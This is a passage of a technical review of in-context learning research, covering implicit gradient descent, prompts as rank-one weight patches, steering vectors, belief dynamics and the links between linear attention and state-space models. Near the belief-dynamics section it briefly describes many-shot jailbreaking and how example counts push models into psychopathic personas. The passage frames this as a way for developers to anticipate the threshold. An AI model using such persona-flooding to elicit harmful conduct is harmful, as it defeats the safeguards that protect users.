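| Outputs, trained | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Outputs, only embeddings and normalization trained | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Outputs, untrained | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Attention, trained | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Attention, only embeddings and normalization trained | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
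| Attention, untrained | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.15 |

On SST2, the untrained model's outputs scored 0.09 and the trained model's 0.05. Training made no difference to the mean output score across the tasks, so this measure fails the second test. Deutch and colleagues summarize their results as showing that untrained models score at least as well as trained ones, but the result for attention is less clear-cut. The trained model had a higher mean, mostly because of SST5, though it did no better than the untrained one on MR or CB. The model may therefore learn something about how attention shifts, but a score of 0.22 is far from a match.

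### Information from later layers

The order in which layers compute also gives reason to doubt the claim. Finetuning layer 3 of a 24-layer model involves computing the loss at the output and passing its gradient back through layers 24 to 4, so the update to layer 3 depends on every later layer. But when the model reads a prompt, layer 3 receives only what layers 1 and 2 have computed. Deutch and colleagues call this constraint layer causality. The regression constructions satisfy it easily, because the gradient of a linear model is a simple function of the data.

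They designed a version of gradient descent that satisfies the constraint. It uses the model's final normalization and unembedding matrix to turn each attention layer's output directly into a next-token prediction, then updates only that layer to improve the prediction. Averaged over all six tasks, the corrected scores were 0.167 for outputs and 0.336 for attention, compared with 0.102 and 0.267 for ordinary finetuning.

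The layer-causal version of gradient descent is more plausible and fits better, which is mildly encouraging, but both scores remain low. Deutch and colleagues point out that it also makes much larger updates, which could have raised the scores for unrelated reasons. The untrained models they compare it with were scored using ordinary gradient descent, so the layer-causal version still needs its own untrained control.

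### What weights could do and what pretraining produces

In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) distinguish two easily confused hypotheses. The first is that, for a given task, some transformer weights make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent. The second is that the weights produced by pretraining on natural text make the two equivalent on any well-defined task. The regression studies support the first hypothesis, either by constructing such weights or by training transformers on the task itself, but only the second would explain in-context learning in GPT.

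Shen and colleagues compared the regression construction with LLaMA-7B to show how much the two differ. At LLaMA's width, over 99.99 percent of the entries in the construction's query and key matrices would be zero, while LLaMA's actual matrices have far fewer entries near zero. This difference in sparsity is weaker evidence than it seems, because rotating the coordinates of the residual stream would fill in the zeros without changing what the layer computes. A better objection is that the construction divides the step size by the number of examples, and nobody has explained how fixed weights would adjust to that number.

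Their main argument is that if in-context learning is equivalent to some algorithm, reordering the examples must change the results of both by the same amount. Standard gradient descent adds up the gradients of all the examples before each step, so order makes no difference. For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 5), a starting weight of 0 and a step size of 0.1, one step gives a weight of 1.2 in either order. But a language model's answers often change when the examples in its prompt are reordered.

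Deutch and colleagues reply that the problem disappears if gradient descent takes the examples one at a time, as it did in Dai and colleagues' experiments. In the small case, the final weight is then 1.12 if (1, 2) comes first and 1.10 if (2, 5) does. So order sensitivity alone doesn't rule out the account, and the question is how large that sensitivity is.

Shen and colleagues measured sensitivity to example order by giving LLaMA-7B eight news articles with topic labels in 10 different orders. Reordering the examples changed the model's output probabilities much more when the examples were in the prompt than when the model was finetuned on them, even with optimizers that update after each small batch. GPT-J and Qwen-7B showed the same pattern. However, Shen and colleagues finetuned for up to 200 passes over the examples, measuring every 20 passes, and sensitivity fell as training continued.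 Dai and colleagues had proposed a single pass, where order should matter more, so this experiment doesn't quite test their proposal.

The same caution applies to the comparison of accuracy. After finetuning on eight examples, LLaMA-7B classified 42 percent of news articles and 49 percent of SST2 reviews correctly, where an answer counted as correct only if it was the model's top choice among all tokens. With 512 examples, these figures rose to 69 and 75 percent, which Shen and colleagues describe as comparable to prompting with far fewer examples. They suggest that a prompted model may recognize the task and rely on what it learned in pretraining. That would also explain why models often answer correctly when the labels in the prompt are random, whereas gradient descent would fit the random labels.

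They also compared the 10 most likely next tokens. A prompted model and a finetuned model shared fewer of these tokens than a model prompted with the same examples in two different orders. Updating only the value matrix of a single layer, as a stand-in for a smaller model inside the large one, did not raise the overlap to that level. But models finetuned with different learning rates or training times also tended to share few top tokens, so a low overlap partly reflects how much finetuning depends on its settings.

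### Tests on newer models

*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, still lists implicit finetuning among the explanations of in-context learning, but a newer comparison is evidence against it. In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave Llama3-8B pairs of integers from 0 to 99, divided by a straight line into two classes with meaningless labels, "Baz" and "Rud". They supplied the same examples either in a prompt or as finetuning data, then tested the model on all 10,000 possible pairs.

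In the main comparison, prompting and finetuning reached similar accuracy at similar speeds but made different errors. With few examples, the prompted model tended to label pairs by which integer was larger, and to repeat an example's label for pairs that shared a number with it. When the line had a slope of 30 or 60 degrees, the prompted model's answers implied a line closer to 45 degrees, the boundary for "which is larger". The finetuned model's answers shifted less toward 45 degrees.

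The prompted model differed most sharply from gradient descent in its response to the order of the labels. When the examples alternated strictly between the two classes, the model gave every new pair the label that continued the alternation, even if that pair had appeared in the prompt with the other label. An algorithm that reduces the error on the examples should not do this.

Finetuning collapsed the activations onto two opposite directions, one per label, while prompting preserved many differences between inputs. Qwen3-8B showed the same contrast. This collapse was weaker when finetuning made only small low-rank changes, so it depends partly on the finetuning method. The evidence linking the collapse to the errors is only correlational. Confavreux and colleagues conclude that medium-sized language models combine the prompt with expectations from pretraining instead of literally running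 gradient descent. They leave larger models to future work.

*In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) extends the analogy to reinforcement learning, using prompts that contain a model's earlier outputs with a score for each. Kaneko and Baldwin construct attention weights that combine the outputs in proportion to their scores, much like REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm. The correspondence is exact only under simplifying conditions. In several language models, attention correlated strongly with the scores and new outputs moved toward the high-scoring ones, but a model that simply imitated the best examples could behave the same way.

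### Learning from prediction errors

The weaker hypothesis that in-context learning is error-driven has held up better. In error-driven learning, an example changes a model's predictions more when the model did not expect it. Gradient descent has this property. If a model gives a 90 percent probability to one of two options, the gradient of the loss with respect to that option's score has a size of 0.1 when the option occurs and 0.9 when the other one does.

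Zhou, Frank and McCoy (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?*, tested this with a method from psycholinguistics. English speakers can say "gave him a book" or "gave a book to him", and after hearing one form, they are more likely to use it. The effect is stronger when the sentence they hear uses the form that is less common for that verb. Zhou and colleagues put a sentence in one of these forms in the prompt and measured which form the model preferred for a second sentence with a different verb.

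They plotted this preference for the "to him" form against how strongly the first verb favors that form. If the first sentence has the "gave him" form, error-driven learning predicts a negative slope, because a verb that favors "to him" makes the sentence more surprising and should push the model further toward "gave him". Finetuning GPT-2 small on the first sentence produced the expected slope. With prompts alone, and with pronouns for the recipient, the results were:

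| Model | Slope | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | −0.037 | −0.090 to 0.015 |
| Llama 2 7B | −0.086 | −0.126 to −0.045 |
| Llama 2 13B | −0.099 | −0.134 to −0.063 |
| GPT-3 (davinci-002) | −0.078 | −0.114 to −0.043 |

The effect appears in the larger models, though it doesn't grow steadily with size. It is also fragile, since every interval included zero when the recipient was a noun, as in "gave the judge a book". Zhou and colleagues titled an earlier version of the paper *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Gradient-Based Learning?* (2024), and the new title fits the evidence better.

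Even if surprising examples clearly caused larger shifts, that would not single out gradient descent. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) derives the same effect from Bayesian inference. Suppose a reader is 90 percent sure that a text favors form A. Form A appears 90 percent of the time if the text favors it and 10 percent of the time otherwise, so the reader's overall probability for A is 0.82. Updating by Bayes' rule, without any gradient, raises that probability to 0.89 if the reader sees A and lowers it to 0.50 if the reader sees the other form. A consistent Bayesian's expected change is zero, so when there are two possible outcomes, the rarer one always causes the larger shift.

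Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, looked for the error inside three Llama models. They recorded activations at the verb after several sentences of one form, averaged them, and added the average to the activations in a run without those sentences. From layer 15 of Llama-2-13B onward, the added vector made the model prefer the form used in those sentences. The vectors also contained an error-like quantity, the difference between the verb's usual preference and the form that occurred. Editing this quantity changed the model's later preferences as error-driven learning predicts.

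Without editing, however, the vectors produced the opposite slope, and verbs that favor "to him" pushed the model toward that form instead of away from it. The information was present, but adding the vectors did not reproduce the error-driven effect that full prompts showed. The error-like quantity also overlaps heavily with the form of the sentence, and activations from another position might give a different result. The researchers suggest that a single added vector may be too simple, and that the error-driven part of in-context learning may act more like a low-rank change to the MLP weights, the kind that *Learning without training* (2025) derives from a prompt.

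## Prompts as temporary changes to weights

*Learning without training*, by Benoit Dherin and colleagues at Google, derives an exact form of the idea that a prompt acts like a low-rank change to the MLP weights. Dai and colleagues had treated the examples in a prompt as an update to an attention layer, which required them to drop the softmax. The newer derivation leaves attention as it is and changes the MLP after it, so it covers softmax attention and prompts of any kind.

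### A rank-one patch for a missing prompt

Suppose first that a block has no residual connections or normalization. Let $a$ be the attention output at the last token when some part of the prompt is missing, and $a+\delta$ the output when that part is present. The MLP begins by multiplying this vector by its first weight matrix, $W$, and everything later in the block depends only on the result. A changed matrix $W+\Delta W$ therefore makes up for the missing text if

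$$(W+\Delta W)\,a = W(a+\delta)$$

One solution is

$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,a^\top}{\lVert a\rVert^2}$$

because $a^\top a = \lVert a\rVert^2$, which leaves $\Delta W a = W\delta$. The change is a rank-one update.

For example, let $W$ be the identity, and let the attention output be (1, 0) without the prompt and (1, 1) with it, so that $\delta$ is (0, 1). Then

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (W+\Delta W)\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

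The patched matrix turns the vector without the prompt into the one that the original matrix would have produced with it.

In a block with residual connections, removing the prompt also removes $\delta$ from the stream, so the theorem adds $\delta$ to the bias at the end of the MLP. To patch a whole model, one starts at the first layer and works upward, because each block receives its original input once the block before it gives its original output.

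In a June 2026 revision, the researchers also proved that, of all the matrix changes that give the MLP the right product, this one has the smallest sum of squared entries. It has no effect on vectors perpendicular to $a$. The formula is the one ROME uses to edit facts, with $a$ as the new key, $W(a+\delta)$ as the new value, and the identity in place of the matrix $C$.

### Why the theorem covers almost everything

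Innocenti (2025), in *In-Context Learning Demystified?*, called the derivation "remarkably simple". It uses only one fact about attention, which is that its output is not zero. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the theorem to every token position and to blocks with layer normalization. Their general formula takes any two MLP inputs, $f$ and $g$, and sets

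$$\Delta W = \frac{W(g-f)\,f^\top}{\lVert f\rVert^2}$$

The patched matrix then produces the same output for $f$ as the original did for $g$. The formula doesn't require $g$ to come from a longer version of the same text. If $f$ came from a recipe and $g$ from a tax form, a rank-one patch would still make the outputs match.

The theorem therefore holds for transformers with random weights as well as trained ones. Dherin and colleagues point out that it also holds when a recurrent layer replaces attention. The theorem fails the first two tests as a claim about what a trained model has learned.

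The patch also depends on the query, the token whose output it has to preserve, so a model that generates a paragraph needs a new patch for every token. Suppose the same prompt shifts another query's attention output from (0, 1) to (0, 2). The patch from the example leaves (0, 1) unchanged, because that vector is perpendicular to (1, 0). An attention output of (2, 0) with the same shift should become (2, 1), but the patch turns it into (2, 2).

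Computing the patch requires $\delta$, which requires running attention on the full prompt. By then, attention has selected whatever the model will use from the examples. The theorem rewrites the result as a matrix but doesn't explain how attention makes that selection.

This weakens the claim that the mechanism explains in-context learning. Dherin and colleagues argued in the first version of their paper that it "may be the reason" language models can learn in context, but in the revision they argue only that it may help explain this ability. An untrained transformer gets an equally exact patch from every prompt and learns nothing from any of them, so an explanation of in-context learning has to show why a trained model's patches improve its answers.

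### Gradient descent on a linear loss

*Learning without training* also describes the patches as a form of learning. As a prompt grows by one token at a time, the patch changes. Let $A_i$ be the attention output after $i$ tokens of the prompt, $a$ the output for the query alone, and $W_i$ the patched matrix. Subtracting one patch from the next gives

$$W_{i+1} = W_i - h\,G_i, \qquad h = \frac{1}{\lVert a\rVert^2}, \qquad G_i = W(A_i - A_{i+1})\,a^\top$$

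This is a gradient descent step with step size $h$ if $G_i$ is the gradient of some loss. Such a loss is easy to find:

$$L_i(W) = \mathrm{trace}(G_i^\top W)$$

The trace is the sum of each entry of $W$ times the matching entry of $G_i$. The loss is therefore linear in $W$, and its gradient is $G_i$ for every $W$.

The same construction works for any sequence. For example, the sequence 5, 2, 9 can be described as gradient descent with a step size of 1. The first step descends the loss $3w$, whose gradient is 3, and the second descends $-7w$. But each loss is derived from the step it is supposed to explain, and neither has a minimum that the sequence could approach. The loss invented to turn value vectors into "meta-gradients" in Dai and colleagues' account was also linear.

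The researchers acknowledge in the revision that any sequence of updates can be written in this form. A follow-up from the same group, *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2026), nevertheless cites the gradient form as a reason to think that the weight changes are "not merely algebraic rearrangements". The gradient form can't support that conclusion, because any rearrangement could be written that way.

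Dherin and colleagues also give a version that removes tokens from the front of the prompt one at a time. The final matrix is then a product with one factor per token:

$$W_n = W(I + h_1 M_1)(I + h_2 M_2)\cdots(I + h_n M_n)$$

Matrix products depend on order, as prompts do, and the researchers hope that such formulas could lead to a theory of how prompts combine. But each $M_i$ depends on the query and on every later token, so a phrase has no fixed matrix to study once and reuse.

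### Experiments on linear regression

The researchers respond to these objections by arguing that every contextual layer produces weight changes, but some layers produce more useful ones than others. They support this with experiments on transformers that they trained to do linear regression in context on two-dimensional inputs. None of the experiments involves a language model.

In one experiment on a 10-layer transformer, researchers removed the prompt, patched every layer and compared the block outputs with the originals. The outputs agreed to about one part in a million. Innocenti and Achour found a similarly close match in a five-layer model. The theorem guarantees this agreement, so these results mainly show that the code is correct.

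A comparison with finetuning is more informative about learning. The researchers trained a one-layer model, then gave it examples of a new regression task, either in the prompt or as training data. For finetuning, they updated only the first MLP matrix, one example at a time. Both methods reduced the test error similarly, and in the revised study the prompt's patches also pointed in nearly the same direction as the finetuning updates.

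The alignment between the updates is more interesting than the drop in error, since any two methods that solve the task would reduce the error. But the comparison does not include an untrained model as a control, and such a control had undermined much of the evidence for similarity in GPT models. Even a perfect match would apply only to a one-layer model, on a task where other researchers had already found resemblances to gradient descent.

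In a third experiment, they replaced attention with a standard recurrent layer of comparable size. With attention, each new example changed the patch less than the one before, until the changes nearly vanished, but with the recurrent layer the changes stayed large and erratic. They suggest that this explains why recurrent networks are worse at learning in context.

However, the size of each change is

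$$\lVert W_{i+1} - W_i\rVert = \frac{\lVert W(A_{i+1} - A_i)\rVert}{\lVert a\rVert}$$

which is how far the layer's output moves when a token arrives, after multiplication by a fixed matrix and division by a constant. One could measure this without the theorem. Attention would also tend to settle down without having learned anything, because averaging dilutes each new token more as the prompt grows. An untrained attention layer would be a useful comparison here too.

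### One patch for many queries

A patch that works for only one token has little practical use, so the researchers looked for a static patch, a single matrix change that approximates the prompt's effect on every query. They computed the exact patches for a set of sample queries and fitted one matrix to them by least squares. If query $k$ has the attention output $a_k$ without the prompt and the shift $\delta_k$ with it, the best matrix is

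$$\Delta = \Big(\sum_k W\delta_k\, a_k^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_k a_k a_k^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

provided the inverse exists. With $W$ as the identity, take the queries (1, 0) and (0, 1), both of which the prompt shifts by (0, 1). The solution has a second row of (1, 1) and zeros elsewhere, and it fits both queries exactly. Now add a third query, (1, 1), with the same shift. No matrix fits all three, since a matrix that adds 1 for each of the first two must add 2 for their sum. The least-squares compromise adds 0.667, 0.667 and 1.333.

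In the regression model, the researchers fitted static patches to between 1 and 100 queries and tested them on 100 new queries. A patch fitted to a single query worked for that query but generalized poorly. With more queries, the gap between fitted and new queries narrowed, and the patched model's outputs approached those of the model with the prompt. Two-dimensional regression is a favorable case, because 100 queries cover the possible inputs far better than any sample of sentences could cover a language.

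### Patches in language models

Many current language models have no bias to absorb the shift in the residual stream, so the exact theorem must be adapted for them. Goldwaser and colleagues did this for Gemma 3, an open model family from Google. They apply a rank-one patch to each of the MLP's two input matrices. An RMSNorm step after the MLP multiplies each entry of the output by a learned scale, so they change that scale instead of a bias. They add $\delta_i/u_i$ to the scale for each entry $i$, where $u$ is the MLP's output before scaling.

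The division can produce huge numbers. If an entry of the stream is short by 0.1, the scale changes by 0.2 when $u_i$ is 0.5 and by 100 when $u_i$ is 0.001. This made the number format important. In one test, Goldwaser and colleagues asked Gemma 3 1B for a weather forecast for Mars in the voice of an annoyed robot. They removed the prompt and computed new patches for each token of the reply. In 32-bit arithmetic, the patched model matched the prompted model on every token. In bfloat16, it matched on 87.5 percent of tokens, and a more stable version of the patch raised this to 100 percent. The method also worked for a prompt containing an image and for Falcon, a model with a different design.

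They also identified an architecture for which the theorem fails. If a block ends with RMSNorm and has no learned scale, the MLP's output always has the same length, so it can't make up for an arbitrary shift. No widely used model has this design. The theorem therefore excludes a type of architecture, but not any way of training one.

Goldwaser and colleagues note that infinitely many changes to the weights would give the same output, and that in theory the prompt's whole effect could be put into the last layer. They spread it over all layers to keep each change small. The location of a patch is therefore the researchers' choice, unlike the location of an induction head. They also state that the equivalence doesn't imply that a transformer runs this learning algorithm when it reads a prompt.

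Static patches are a better candidate for the fourth test, which asks for a working tool. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, fitted them to Gemma 3 1B. For each instruction, they ran the model on a few examples with and without it, usually 5 or 10, and recorded the differences layer by layer. They fitted a matrix as above, together with a "thought vector", which is the average of the shifts:

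$$\bar\delta = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \delta_i$$

In the case of the three queries, adding a constant vector fits all of them, whereas no matrix does.

The thought vector closely resembles a steering vector, which researchers add to a model's activations as it runs to strengthen some trait in its output. They commonly find a steering vector by averaging the activations on texts with the trait and subtracting the average on texts without it. Mazzawi and colleagues argue that their derivation explains why this works, because the average is the best constant approximation to the exact shifts. But the average minimizes the squared distance to any set of vectors, however different they are. Steering depends on the shifts being similar enough for one vector to replace them all, which the algebra doesn't guarantee. Their parallel claim about low-rank editing has the same weakness, since any matrix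 is a sum of rank-one updates.

The results varied by task:

| Task | With the prompt (%) | Patched, no prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply three digits | 100 | 100 |
| Translate French words | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| Translate Spanish words | 98.4 | 95.0 |
| Name a country's capital | 79.0 | 47.6 |
| Look up a value among 32 invented ones | 100 | 91 |

The translation scores measure similarity in meaning, and the others measure correct answers. Mazzawi and colleagues also tested an instruction to rewrite toxic comments politely. The patch reduced the share of toxic comments from 90.5 to 6.2 percent and the prompt reduced it to 6.7 percent, although the patched model preserved somewhat less of the original meaning.

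The last row of the table overstates what the patch stored, because the patch had partly fitted the form of the questions used to create it. When the test questions were worded differently, accuracy fell from 91 to 42.7 percent. Even with four invented values, it fell from 100 to 83.3 percent.

These results show that a few examples are enough to turn some instructions into weights. It is less clear whether the theory produced a better tool, because Mazzawi and colleagues compare their patches with prompting but not with ordinary steering vectors or existing editing methods.

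### Prompts and steering vectors as changes in belief

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) also treats prompts and steering vectors as two ways to change a model's belief in a concept, such as a psychopathic persona, but it predicts the effect of combining them. In Bayes' rule, the log-odds of a hypothesis equal its prior log-odds plus the evidence. The paper proposes that examples in a prompt add evidence, while steering shifts the prior.

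For $N$ examples of the persona and a steering vector of strength $m$, the log-odds that the model answers in character are

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + a\,m + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $b$ is the starting log-odds, $a$ and $\gamma$ measure how strongly steering and examples affect the log-odds, and $\alpha$ makes later examples count for less. The steering term is linear because Bigelow and colleagues assume that the model represents the concept as a direction in its activations, and that moving along this direction therefore raises the log-odds at a constant rate.

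Suppose that $b = -4$, $a = 2$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. The probability of an answer in character is then:

| Steering | No examples | 4 examples | 16 examples | 36 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $m=-1$ | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.500 |
| $m=0$ | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.881 |
| $m=1$ | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.982 |

Going from 4 to 16 examples always adds 2 to the log-odds, but the effect on the probability depends on the starting point. It rises by 0.10 in the first row and by 0.38 in the other two. The persona becomes more likely than not once the number of examples passes

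$$N^* = \left(-\frac{a\,m+b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

which is 36, 16 and 4 for the three rows.

To test this, Bigelow and colleagues used five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether the model would say a given statement. Three sets describe psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and the other two describe moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. They put up to 128 in-character answers in the prompt and added steering vectors of various strengths to one layer. They then fitted the formula to the results at some steering strengths and used it to predict the model's average behavior at others.

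For Llama-3.1-8B, the predictions correlated at 0.98 with the measured probabilities, and the predicted crossover points correlated at 0.97 with the observed ones. These correlations were 0.98 and 0.91 for Qwen-2.5-7B, and both were 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. The formula also predicted behavior well in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and on a task with swapped sentiment labels. It was less accurate for traits that models already tend to express, with a correlation of 0.87.

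Unlike the rank-one theorem, this account could have failed, and in some cases it did. Steering had no clear effect on phi-4-mini-instruct. In the other models, very strong steering pushed answers toward chance even after many examples, so the main results exclude those strengths. Most of the tested strengths also lay between strengths used for fitting, which makes them easier to predict than strengths in a new range. Within these limits, the account passes the third test.

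The evidence supports the additive formula more than the Bayesian reading of it. The formula is a logistic regression, and its predictions would be the same if steering were treated as evidence and the examples as a change in the prior. An ideal Bayesian with the likelihood that Bigelow and colleagues assume would give every example equal weight, but they added the exponent $\alpha$ because earlier studies had found diminishing returns from additional examples.

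Steady changes in log-odds can look sudden in behavior, which matters for safety. In many-shot jailbreaking, an attacker fills a long prompt with examples of the conduct they want from the model. A developer who tested the unsteered model in the table with four examples would see the persona in 12 percent of answers, and might not expect to see it in half of them with 16 examples. With a fitted formula, the developer could estimate that threshold in advance, as well as how far steering against the persona would raise it.

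Such an estimate requires measurements for the same model and trait. The 70-billion-parameter model adopted the personas after a few examples, so a threshold from a smaller model could give false reassurance. The experiments also measured whether models agree with statements such as "I'll do whatever it takes to get what I want", not whether they would help with something harmful.

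## Transformers as recurrent and state-space models

Without the softmax, attention builds a matrix from the prompt by adding one rank-one update per token. This makes it a recurrent network, which processes tokens one at a time and stores information from them in a fixed-size state.

### A matrix as the state

Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, replace the exponential in softmax attention with a dot product, $\phi(q)^\top\phi(k)$, where $\phi$ is a fixed function that makes every entry positive. The output for token $t$ becomes

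$$o_t = \frac{S_t\,\phi(q_t)}{z_t^\top \phi(q_t)}, \qquad S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t\,\phi(k_t)^\top, \qquad z_t = z_{t-1} + \phi(k_t)$$

The sums $S$ and $z$ don't involve the query, so the layer can update them once per token and discard the old keys and values.

Their $\phi$ adds 1 to positive entries and takes the exponential of the rest. In the three-token example, the keys of tokens 1 and 2 become (2, 1) and (0.368, 2), and the query of token 2 becomes (2, 0.368). The state after each token is

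$$S_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},\; z_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0.736 & 4 \end{pmatrix},\; z_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2.368 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

Applying $S_2$ to the query gives (4.368, 2.943), and dividing by 5.839 gives an output of (0.748, 0.504). Softmax attention gave (0.893, 0.214) for the same token.

No finite state reproduces softmax attention exactly, because the exponential of $q^\top k$ is an infinite sum of powers and each power needs its own entries in $\phi$. An ordinary transformer stores every past key and value, so its memory grows with the length of the text. Attention is therefore exactly equivalent to a recurrent network of fixed size only when $\phi$ is finite-dimensional, which excludes softmax.

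Its main benefit was speed. Each new token takes the same amount of computation however long the text is, and Katharopoulos and colleagues generated very long sequences up to 4,000 times faster. They did this by training a different model rather than by learning how existing transformers work.

### Fast weights and the delta rule

Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) point out in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* that this design, apart from the normalization, dates from the early 1990s. In a fast weight programmer, one network learns "slow" weights by gradient descent and uses them to update the "fast" weights of another network as it processes its input. The updates add outer products to the fast weights, as in linear attention.

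The older description suggested a capacity limit. Only 64 keys can be orthogonal in 64 dimensions, so a layer with 64 features should begin to make errors retrieving stored key-value pairs when it holds around 64 of them. Schlag and colleagues trained models to recall random key-value pairs, increasing the number from 20 to 600. Linear attention with 64 features began to make errors at about 60 pairs, and versions with 128, 256 and 384 features did so near their own limits. Softmax attention did better than all of them.

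This limit is far below the one Nichani and colleagues proved because Schlag and colleagues measured error in the whole retrieved vector. Interference adds error to that vector long before it changes which token scores highest.

A second weakness is that adding outer products can't replace an old value. If a key of length 1 already returns 3 and the model adds the value 5 under the same key, the key returns 8. Schlag and colleagues therefore used the delta rule, a learning rule from 1960 that stores only the difference between the new value and what the memory already returns:

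$$W_t = W_{t-1} + \beta_t\left(v_t - W_{t-1}\phi(k_t)\right)\phi(k_t)^\top$$

With $\beta = 1$ the key now returns 5, and with $\beta = 0.5$ it returns 4. The model computes $\beta$ from each token, so it can learn when to overwrite. The update is one gradient step on the squared recall error, and ROME's edit has a similar form.

In language models with about 90 million parameters, the delta rule lowered perplexity on Wikipedia text from 33.0 with plain addition to 31.5. A softmax transformer scored 29.6. When the models carried their state from one stretch of text to the next, perplexity exceeded 260 with plain addition but was 29.4 with the delta rule.

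*Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) describes many newer designs, including Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet, as fast weight programmers with different update rules. This catalog is useful for designing layers, but it can't show what a trained layer has stored.

### State-space duality and Mamba-2

State-space models came from another direction, the mathematics of systems that change over time. Each input $x_t$ changes a hidden state $h_t$, from which the model reads its output:

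$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t^\top h_t$$

Mamba, a language model architecture that Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, computes $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ from the text, so it can keep some tokens and ignore others. Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, considered the case where $A_t$ multiplies the whole state by a single number $a_t$ between 0 and 1. Unrolling the recurrence then gives

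$$y_t = \sum_{s\le t} \left(a_t a_{t-1}\cdots a_{s+1}\right)\left(C_t^\top B_s\right) x_s$$

This is linear attention without normalization, with $C$ as the query, $B$ as the key and $x$ as the value. The product of the $a$'s replaces the ones in the causal mask and reduces the weight of older tokens.

Without softmax or scaling, the output for token 3 in the running example was (2, −4). If every $a$ is 0.5, the weight on token 1 falls from 2 to 0.5 and the weight on token 2 changes from −2 to −1, so the output is (0.5, −2). Multiplying the state matrix by 0.5 before adding each new outer product gives the same output.

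The identity holds for any weights, but only if there is no softmax and every part of the state decays at the same rate. The original Mamba violates the second condition because each entry of its state has its own decay rate. Dao and Gu also prove that a mask allows a recurrence with a bounded state only if its blocks below the diagonal have low rank.

The duality led to a faster algorithm, which cuts a text into blocks, processes each block in the attention form, which runs fast on graphics chips, and passes a recurrent state between blocks. It ran 2 to 8 times faster than Mamba's original algorithm and allowed a much larger state. The resulting model, Mamba-2, had a perplexity of 6.09 at 2.7 billion parameters, compared with 6.22 for Mamba and 6.13 for a transformer.

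Replacing 6 of Mamba-2's 64 layers with softmax attention lowered perplexity further, to 5.95. Dao and Gu suggest that the attention layers look up specific earlier tokens, so the recurrent layers don't have to compress everything into their state. Perplexity can't confirm this claim about mechanism. Not every idea carried over to Mamba-2, since feature maps that other researchers had designed to imitate softmax brought essentially no benefit.

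### Hidden attention matrices in Mamba

If a state-space model is a kind of attention, researchers might be able to inspect its attention weights. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, unrolled the original Mamba in the same way. For each channel, meaning one coordinate of the token vectors, the influence of token $s$ on token $t$ is

$$\tilde\alpha_{t,s} = C_t^\top \left(A_t A_{t-1}\cdots A_{s+1}\right) B_s$$

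These weights can be negative and needn't sum to one. There are also many more of them, since each layer has 384 channels in a tiny vision Mamba but 3 heads in a comparable transformer.

The formula distinguishes Mamba from older state-space models, whose matrices are the same for every input. But a Mamba with random weights also has hidden attention, so the existence of hidden attention gives no information about training. The value of hidden attention depends on whether its matrices are useful.

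Ali and colleagues used them to draw heat maps of the image regions behind a classification. They compared a small vision Mamba with a small vision transformer, using raw attention, attention rollout and an attribution method that also uses gradients. In the first two tests they blacked out pixels in order of relevance and averaged the model's accuracy as more disappeared. The third measured how well the map separated the object from its background. Each cell gives Mamba first and the transformer second:

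| Method | Most relevant pixels removed first (lower is better) | Least relevant removed first (higher is better) | Pixels correctly separated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 17.3 / 20.7 | 34.0 / 40.8 | 67.6 / 59.7 |
| Rollout | 18.8 / 20.6 | 41.9 / 43.5 | 71.0 / 66.8 |
| Attribution | 16.6 / 15.4 | 39.6 / 48.1 | 74.7 / 79.3 |

Mamba's maps separated objects better than the transformer's with the two simpler methods, but worse with the best one. The removal tests are harder to interpret. Mamba usually lost more accuracy whichever pixels were removed first, and Ali and colleagues suggest that it may just be more sensitive to blacked-out patches. They also warn that such scores can't show that one model is more explainable than another. Still, the equivalence produced a usable tool that Mamba had lacked, and *Evaluating protein binding interfaces with PUMBA* (2025) uses it to explain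 a model of protein binding.

### Editing, steering and probing recurrent models

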